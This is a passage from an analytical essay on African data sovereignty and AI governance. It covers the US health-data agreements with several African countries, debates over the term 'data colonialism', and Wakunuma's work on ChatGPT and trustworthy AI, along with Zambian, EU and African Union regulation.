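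Kenya signed too, but on better terms than the first draft offered. According to Health Policy Watch's *Kenya's High Court Suspends US Health Deal*, the draft gave the United States unrestricted access to Kenyan health data. After protests, the final version made data sharing subject to Kenyan law. According to Spillebeen (2026), in *Datakolonialisme*, Kenya would provide seven years of data in return for $1.6 billion over five years. Consumer groups sued, and Semafor reported that a court suspended the deal within weeks. Munga and Mosero (2026), in *Kenya's Health Deal Is a Stress Test*, explain that the petitioners relied on Kenya's constitution and its data protection and digital health laws. An appeal court lifted the suspension in May 2026.

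Other governments refused. *U.S. health aid meets resistance across Africa* (You, Gao and Xu, 2026) reports that Ghana rejected a five-year agreement that would have required it to share 25 years of health records. The head of Ghana's Data Protection Commission told the reporters that ten American bodies would have had access without asking Ghana first. Zimbabwe withdrew because it would have had to share data and biological samples with no guarantee of getting the vaccines or treatments developed from them. The three reporters work for Xinhua, China's state news agency, which has an interest in making American aid look bad, but they quote named African officials.

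Zambia shelved its deal in May after Washington tied it to an agreement on minerals. By October it was planning to sign a revised version worth $3.6 billion. ABC News' *Zambia will sign $3.6 billion health plan with US* (2026) reports that this version no longer includes the clauses on patient data and specimens.

A donor needs some of this information to know whether its medicines reach patients, but that hardly explains a demand for 25 years of records in return for five years of funding. Zimbabwe's complaint also strengthens the chapter's vaccine comparison, because the same deal covers both the data that leaves the country and the medicine it may not receive in return.

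These cases fit the chapter's emphasis on dependency better than Birhane's emphasis on corporations. Frank Ssekamwa, a Ugandan lawyer, told Lerner and Barry-Jester that accepting meant exploitation and refusing meant death, and called this "the essence of digital colonialism". Uganda can keep its records, but the United States got access to them because Uganda needed the money.

### Colonialism without conquest

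Some critics think "colonialism" is the wrong word. Segura and Waisbord, whose objection Couldry and Mejias discuss, point out that technology companies do not use brutal physical violence, and suggest "data extractivism" as more accurate. Couldry and Mejias answer that colonial methods always varied. They argue that law and scientific record-keeping replaced force in many colonies, while the claim of a few to the whole world's resources remained constant. Their answer shows that violence was not colonialism's only tool, but it also makes the definition so wide that it could cover almost any ambitious global company.

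Antonio Casilli, another scholar they cite, warned in 2017 against treating every unequal relationship between countries as neocolonial, because this can make formerly colonised countries look like mere victims. The health agreements support his warning. Ghana and Zimbabwe rejected them, and Zambia held out until the data clauses were removed, which no colony could have done. Uganda's choice was much less free, but a policy-maker would want to understand the difference between Uganda and Zambia, and calling both cases colonial doesn't help.

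Wakunuma and her co-authors could drop the word "colonialism" without weakening their argument much. Their recommendation that Africans should control the data behind African AI requires only the premise that dependency is harmful. The Ugandan terms support that premise whatever they are called. The historical comparison adds a reason for suspicion when a powerful outsider takes something and calls it help.

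### Chinese companies

The chapter lists Alibaba, a Chinese company, among the technology giants "from the Global North". This may be a slip, but Chinese companies are a problem for a theory about Northern ownership. They build a good deal of African infrastructure, though China was itself a victim of European imperialism and never colonised Africa. Such a theory has to either leave them out or count China as part of the North.

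Couldry and Mejias avoid the problem by describing data colonialism as a system with two poles, China and the West. They also report scholar Michael Kwet's argument that American companies have far more power worldwide than Chinese ones, which would justify paying more attention to American companies but not ignoring Chinese ones. The simplest fix for the chapter would be to refer to foreign control instead of Northern control, since its argument about dependency would apply to Huawei as much as to Google.

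The word is also useful to rivals. Xinhua ran its criticism of the American health agreements under the heading "Digital colonialism".

### Protection from one's own government

The chapter's most troubling example is Huawei. The Kenyan government uses the company's facial recognition technology to help the police, and the authors note concerns that Kenya has too few rules to ensure responsible use. They add that Uganda's government reportedly bought similar technology to spy on political opponents. The company is foreign, but in both cases an African government chose to watch its own citizens. African ownership of the cameras and images would not have protected those citizens and might have made the spying easier.

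Birhane also cites Vumacam, a private surveillance company in Johannesburg whose software tends to flag Black people, often manual labourers, as behaving unusually. Another example is Kenya's plan for a national biometric identity system, which threatened to shut out minorities who had long struggled to get the necessary papers. Mudeyi and Effoduh, who want states to have sovereignty over data, concede that AI surveillance in Africa serves domestic elites as well as foreign powers.

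A defender of local control can reply that Kenyans have more power over their own government than over a company in California. They can vote the government out or take it to court. Kenya's High Court delayed the identity system in 2020 and suspended the American health agreement nearly six years later. In both cases, an independent court with laws it could apply protected Kenyans. Opponents of the Ugandan government may not be able to count on such a court or such laws, and their data could be safer on a server abroad.

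### The costs of keeping data at home

The usual legal tool for local control is data localisation, which requires companies to store data in the country where they collect it. This is expensive where electricity is unreliable. One of Abraham's developers asked how anyone could train models when the internet was unstable and the power kept going off. Most of these developers rent computing abroad because they have few alternatives, so a strict localisation rule would hurt them before it hurt Google, which can afford to build a data centre.

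A government could limit the damage by keeping only sensitive data, such as medical records, at home and letting the rest leave the country. But storing data at home doesn't ensure control over it. The Ugandan agreement gives Americans direct access to the country's own systems, wherever the servers are. Rules about who may see the data, for what purpose and for how long would give a government more control than rules about where it is stored.

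### More African data, but on what terms?

Another difficulty comes from the chapter itself, which warns against foreign control of African data but also says that global datasets contain too little data from Africa and that adding more would reduce bias. Barrett (2026), in *Toward Self-Determined AI Development in Africa*, compares data to the cash crops that lenders once pressed African countries to grow for export. When prices fell, the growers suffered and the lenders were barely affected. Barrett warns that Africans could end up in the same position if they collect data mainly to make other people's datasets more diverse. The essay offers no figures on the market for data, but the risk is easy to see because a buyer who has a copy of the data doesn't need to buy it again.

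The two aims are compatible if Africans can set terms, though the chapter doesn't specify them. Consent is the obvious place to start, but it means little when a country that refuses would lose its HIV medicines. Refusal by individuals has drawbacks too. A Kenyan activist told Spillebeen that when news of the American agreement came out, many people stopped giving community health workers the information those workers need to look after their neighbours.

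Payment alone is no better. In Uganda and Kenya, the payments end two years before access to the records does, and the money goes to health programmes, not to the patients whose records are shared. Patients may well benefit from the programmes, but they have no say in what happens to their records afterwards.

Shared ownership is more promising because it can continue after the sale. Barrett wants local data providers to lead and own African data collections and to run them for their own purposes. Such an organisation could license recordings of Yoruba speech to a foreign company, insist on a share of any product, and refuse to renew if the company broke the terms. It would still have to decide who represents the speakers, and it could not easily remove its data from a finished model.

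Even good terms of ownership don't settle what the data will be used for. The data that helps the chapter's Ghanaian company to recognise Black faces would also help the police in Nairobi or Kampala to pick a protester out of a crowd. Better data would help people whom a system misidentifies, but it may make people the government is looking for less safe. To protect both groups, an owner who licensed the images would have to forbid some uses altogether.

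## The case for African AI governance, from ChatGPT to Zambia's parliament, 2023 to 2026

A data owner who forbids some uses of its images needs a regulator or a court to enforce the restriction. Since 2023, Wakunuma has concentrated on this role of public authorities and on generative AI, systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or computer code. A company in California can offer a chatbot to users in Lusaka before any Zambian authority has examined it.

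### ChatGPT's benefits and harms in Africa

In *Africa, ChatGPT, and Generative AI Systems*, Wakunuma and Eke (2024) aim to give the benefits as much attention as the dangers. They argue that Africa must not miss out on technologies that might ease its problems, and that dwelling on the harms could deter investors and lead governments to overregulate. This view of foreign AI is more favourable than the warnings about Northern control in the 2023 book, which also carries both their names.

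Their method combines three checklists of ethical issues. Anticipatory technology ethics, which the philosopher Philip Brey developed, covers problems in a technology itself, in the products that use it and in what people do with them. Ethical impact assessment is a set of questions for developers and officials to ask about a project before it goes ahead. ETICA is the catalogue of issues from one of the EU projects Wakunuma had worked on. Bernd Stahl and Eke had already applied the merged list to ChatGPT. For each issue, they described possible good and bad effects, then rated from one to three how likely each effect was and how much it would matter. Wakunuma and Eke picked out the issues in the resulting spreadsheet with a total of three or more and discussed them with Africa in mind.

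The threshold is low. If "total" means the sum of the two ratings, an issue drops out only when it gets the lowest mark on both. A bigger problem is that Stahl and Eke had rated ChatGPT in general, and Wakunuma and Eke did not rate it again for African conditions. An unreliable power supply or a language with little text online could change either rating. They do say that their selection was a matter of interpretation and that others may read the scores differently.

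The benefits they foresee are mostly practical. A chatbot could explain homework to pupils and translate in schools that use several languages. It could advise farmers on pests, weather and market prices, and answer common health questions in places with few doctors. The authors report no trials with pupils, farmers or nurses.

They single out four concerns as distinctive. The first two are bias and the loss of cultural diversity, which both arise because models learn largely from the internet, where African languages and customs are scarce. The third is justice between generations, because training large models uses a great deal of energy and later generations will live with the emissions. The fourth is exploited labour, for which they cite reports about African workers who helped OpenAI prepare its model. Quechua speakers could raise the first two concerns as well, and the emissions affect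 everyone. The labour concern is the most specifically African, and also the easiest for an African government to act on, since the workers are within its borders.

Yet Wakunuma and Eke's governance proposals oddly include nothing on the people who label data, or on energy. They want laws, partly modelled on the European Union's 2024 AI Act, that require AI systems to be fair, transparent and tested for bias. They also want African ethical guidelines, representative data for training language models, strong protection for patients' records, and a way for citizens to challenge a public service's AI system and get redress. A health ministry could impose most of this on the systems it buys, but representative training data would be harder to get. If Zambia alone demanded it of OpenAI, the company could ignore the demand or leave the market, and Wakunuma and Eke don't explain how a small country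 would get its way.

They also called the scope of what such systems can do "very limited", which is badly out of date. By late 2026 the best systems could finish software jobs that would take a skilled engineer a day or more, and had proved theorems that mathematicians had been stuck on for decades. The case for governance didn't depend on AI being limited, because even a weak system can do harm if officials trust it too much, and a strong one can do more damage. The change matters more for the balance the authors wanted to strike. More capable systems make the promised help for farmers more believable, so overregulation would sacrifice more, but they can also take over more of a worker's job. Greater capability doesn't settle the complaint about data, because a model that excels at mathematics may still have learned little about growing maize in Zambia's Eastern Province.

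### Six questions for trustworthy AI

In *Trustworthy AI*, Eke, Wakunuma and colleagues (2025) compare African ideas of trust with a list of seven requirements from an expert group that the European Commission set up in 2018. The requirements are human oversight, technical robustness, privacy, transparency, fairness, social and environmental well-being, and accountability. Wakunuma edited the book with Eke, Simi Akintoye and George Ogoh, and the four wrote its introduction and last chapter.

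The editors accept all seven and add others, including affordability, adaptability to local conditions and "decoloniality". They worry about the "Brussels effect", in which countries elsewhere follow European rules, as happened with data protection. They don't want African governments to adopt the AI Act blindly. They also expect African societies to put collective privacy ahead of individual privacy. This could be dangerous in a clinic, where a woman with HIV may need more protection from her neighbours than from a software company.

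Wakunuma is the first author of the last chapter, which explains decoloniality. Coloniality, in this literature, means the patterns of power between coloniser and colonised that outlast colonial rule, and decoloniality means actively undoing them. The authors compare decolonisation to getting a stranger out of the house, and decoloniality to the cleaning and repairs afterwards. They then turn the idea into six questions about an AI system, which come down to whether its makers:

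- built in local languages, beliefs and values
- used local data that local people own and control
- used local experts, or trained some where there were none
- shared the profits from any local minerals fairly
- gave communities a say in the system's development and use
- paid local workers fairly.

This is more usable than the 2023 roadmap. An auditor could answer the last question by checking a payroll, and it covers the data labellers whom the 2024 proposals left out.

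ChatGPT would fail the question about data, and probably others. The authors write that a system that has not been through this process "will not and should not be considered trustworthy for any context in Africa". Taken literally, that rules out ChatGPT, which Wakunuma and Eke had recommended for farms, schools and clinics only a year earlier, so it makes more sense to treat the questions as a scale. The authors' suggestions of audits, certificates and measures of diversity support this reading, though they admit that measuring diversity could become a box-ticking exercise. But they don't say how much each answer should count, so a regulator would not know whether to approve a crop-advice service that works well in Bemba and pays its Zambian staff well but stores everything on a foreign company's terms.

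A surveillance system that Zambians built with Zambian data could do well on the six questions and still be oppressive. However, Eke and colleagues add decoloniality to the European requirements without replacing any, so the system would also have to meet the requirements for privacy and human oversight.

### How the EU AI Act can reach a firm in Lusaka

Suppose a start-up in Lusaka writes software that ranks job applicants and sells it to a hospital in Lyon. The EU's AI Act covers anyone who puts an AI system on the European market, wherever the company is based, and classes recruitment software as high-risk. The start-up would have to document the risks, examine its training data for bias, keep technical records, and design the software so that a person can overrule it. It would also have to assess its own compliance and appoint a representative in the EU. A 2026 amendment postponed these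 duties until December 2027.

The Act applies even if the software stays in Zambia and the hospital sends the applications to the start-up in Lusaka for ranking, because the hospital uses the result in the EU. If all the customers are Zambian, the Act doesn't apply, although a firm that hopes to export may follow it anyway to avoid maintaining two versions.

All this work would do little for applicants in Lusaka. The Act requires data suited to the place where a system is used, so software that meets the requirement for Lyon may never have been tested on Zambian school certificates or surnames. A French company that sold similar software only to Zambian employers, who ran it themselves, would have no obligations to Zambian applicants under the Act. This gap is a better reason for African rules than any difference between African and European ideas of trust, because it would remain even if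 the two continents agreed on every principle.

### Zambia's parliament and its expiring strategy

In November 2024 Wakunuma held the first of a series of AI workshops for Zambian parliamentarians and policymakers. The International Science Partnerships Fund, a British government scheme, paid for the series, and the last workshop was due in March 2025, according to De Montfort University's *DMU researcher among most influential women in AI ethics* (February 2025). In 2024 she also gave a keynote in Lucerne on ethical guidance for AI, and spoke about AI governance at the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, the African Union's human rights body. The Centre for Human Rights, University of Pretoria's *Have your say* invites comments on the Commission's draft study of AI and human rights, which a 2021 resolution ordered.

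Wakunuma told De Montfort University that policymakers should make sure the AI systems they bring in can cope with their countries' problems and respect people's privacy. This standard is much more modest than the six questions, and a minister could write it into a purchasing contract now. She also said the workshops had shown that participants' understanding of AI varied, and she called for more education.

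Later survey results support Wakunuma on the need for education. Zambia's National Assembly surveyed its members and staff, and its head of technology, Mwaula Solopi, presented the results at a webinar in April 2026. According to the Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Transforming Parliaments webinar series* (2026), 59% of respondents said they understood the ethical issues and 47% the privacy concerns, while 92% wanted continuous training. People tend to overrate their own understanding, so the true figures may be lower. The Assembly then ran separate training for members, administrators and technical staff, including a two-day workshop with the University of Pretoria and the National Institute of Public Administration. The training can't be attributed to Wakunuma's workshops. Solopi warned about people who upload protected information to public websites, and the training was partly about using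 AI safely at work, which may not prepare members to draft an AI law.

Her workshops came too late to have much influence on Zambia's AI strategy, which the government launched in the same month as the first one. The strategy aims to make the country a regional hub for "AI for development" and, as Research ICT Africa's *Decoding Zambia's National AI Strategy through a Just AI lens* explains, promotes AI in health, farming, education, mining, climate and public services. The Global Center on AI Governance's *African countries are racing to create AI strategies* reports that the Tony Blair Institute gave technical assistance and the Finnish government and a USAID programme contributed. British money also paid for Wakunuma's workshops. Outside help doesn't make the strategy foreign, but who writes the first draft matters if Africans are to set the terms.

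The strategy is not binding, and Zambia has no law specifically on AI. People in the criminal justice system already use ChatGPT and several other tools without training, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *AI use in Zambia's criminal justice system* (2026). Zambia's 2021 data protection law lets people refuse purely automated decisions that affect them significantly, but it would probably not help a defendant whose magistrate consulted a chatbot before signing the sentence, because a person made the decision.

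The strategy ends at the close of 2026. Lusaka Times (2026) reports that Zambia is a pilot country for UNESCO's revised method of assessing readiness for AI, which could inform the next strategy. Zambia is also looking for partners. Whitehead (2026) reports in *Zambian Officials Set Sovereignty Conditions While Deepening AI Cooperation With China* that it opened talks with China in August 2026 on AI infrastructure, skills and local applications. If Wakunuma's workshops influence Zambian policy, they will most likely do so through the next strategy and the terms of such deals.

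### The African Union's strategy and the safety agenda

Fifty-odd countries acting together would have a better chance than Zambia of getting OpenAI to listen. The African Union adopted its *Continental AI Strategy* in July 2024, a month after Wakunuma and Eke's paper came out. It shares their hopes for health, farming and education, and in the foreword it expects AI to help bring about a "cultural renaissance". CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, counts 15 recommended actions, including work on the differences between national laws that hinder cross-border data flows. The plan covers 2025 to 2030, with the first two years set aside for research, public engagement and raising money, so at the end of 2026 the more specific policy measures are still to come.

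The Union cannot simply impose them. The Bennett School of Public Policy at Cambridge (2025) analysed 99 African Union documents and found mostly general digital policies and communiqués. It also found non-binding mandates, overlapping drafts and fragmented coordination on AI.

In February 2026 the African Union Commission signed an agreement with Google on AI and cloud infrastructure, which the African Union (2026) says aims to build Africa's "sovereign digital capacity". Wakunuma and her co-authors had warned a year earlier that African dependence on big technology companies' cloud services limits control over data, and that these companies increasingly pay for policy discussions in Africa to influence the rules. The Commission may find it awkward to press for strict rules on a company that is helping to build its infrastructure, though the agreement doesn't show that Google has influenced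 any rule.

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025), by Segun, Adams and colleagues, is more specific about institutions. Its five proposals are a policy approach that puts the rights of the most vulnerable first, an African AI safety institute, public education about AI, an early-warning system with tests in more than 25 African languages, and a yearly forum under the African Union. The language tests would be particularly useful to Wakunuma and Eke, who offer no measurements to support their complaint about bias. If a regulator could show that a health chatbot gave twice as many dangerous answers in Bemba as in English, it would have evidence to present to the company.

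iAfrica, a news site, reports that the University of Cape Town will host an African hub for AI safety, security and peace under a British and Canadian programme. The hub is meant to train researchers and policymakers and work on reducing AI's risks, but it is a university laboratory and has no power to order a company to fix anything. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026) lists the African safety agenda among its areas of work.

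### Who would enforce the rules?

Zimbabwe's AI strategy, launched in March 2026, does two things that Wakunuma's 2023 and 2025 books ask for. Wanyama's *Zimbabwe's National AI Strategy* explains that the strategy bases AI governance on Ubuntu as well as human rights, and favours local data infrastructure over foreign storage. But African Law Matters' *Strategy Without Statute* points out that legislation, enforcement and institutional readiness are all still missing. Without them, the strategy's mention of Ubuntu does little to help a Zimbabwean whom an AI system wrongly refuses a loan.

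One reply to the enforcement objection is to start with existing laws. For *Responsible artificial intelligence in Africa*, Plantinga and colleagues examined policy and legislation in 12 African countries and found banking procedures for managing mathematical models, and laws on electronic transactions that deal with accountability and human oversight. A central bank that already inspects lenders' models would not need an AI act to ask how an AI model treats women. The Kenyan challenge to the American health agreement also relied on laws that were not written for AI. This seems to be the best answer to the objection, although it works only where the existing regulator does its job.

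In African AI governance, expertise is scarcer than law. Plantinga and colleagues warn that many African states lack the staff to deal with global technology companies, which know far more about their products than regulators do, and that treating AI as wholly exceptional could make officials even more dependent on consultants. They discuss regulatory "sandboxes", in which a company tests a system under a regulator's supervision before general release, and temporary laws that lapse unless legislators renew them. Both let officials learn as they regulate. But a sandbox still needs someone who can judge whether the trial went well, so it reduces the need for experts less than its supporters might hope.

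The shortage of computing power is a weaker objection to regulating AI than to building African models. Training a large model takes a data centre, but testing a finished one on 500 medical questions in Nyanja takes only a modest budget and some Nyanja speakers with medical knowledge. African governments could therefore demand evidence from foreign suppliers long before they could replace them.

### Fifty-odd rulebooks and the small firm

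If the start-up in Lusaka expanded to Malawi and Zimbabwe, it might have to satisfy three sets of African rules as well as the European rules. Wakunuma's emphasis on culture makes this objection harder to answer, because rules that must fit one country's values won't necessarily match its neighbours' rules. She and Eke want African policies to be comparable with international standards and tailored to local conditions, but they don't say which should take priority when the two conflict.

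Politicians have noticed the danger. At a workshop in Lusaka, a committee chair of the Pan-African Parliament, the African Union's assembly, called for countries to harmonise their AI policies, according to Zambia Monitor's *AU Pan-African parliament pushes for harmonized AI policy, digital inclusion across Africa*. A forum of southern African parliaments, including Zambia's, has urged its region to pass laws that promote AI while protecting users, the Parliament of South Africa's *SADC Parliamentary Forum concludes 57th Assembly* reports. Most African countries have no AI strategy, the OECD found, let alone a binding law that would need reconciling with others, so there is still time to harmonise. But the precedent is discouraging, because the African Union's convention on cybersecurity and data protection, adopted in 2014, took nine years to get the 15 ratifications it needed to come into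 force.

Countries could realistically compromise by agreeing on a few common rules, such as what a company must document, how it must test a system and where people can complain, and letting each country decide on languages and forms of consent. Regulators could also accept the paperwork the start-up had prepared for Lyon and ask only for new tests on Zambian applicants.

That would help with the cost to small firms, which worries Wakunuma and Eke too. They propose aligning with international standards so that African companies can compete fairly. But a start-up that rents its computing from Amazon would struggle with the 2025 chapter's question about local control of data, just as it would with a strict data localisation rule. Exempting small firms would be a mistake, since a farmer can lose her land through a bad decision by a lender with five employees as easily as through one by a bank.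 It would be fairer to set the duties by how much harm a system can do, and to have the regulator supply the tests for free.
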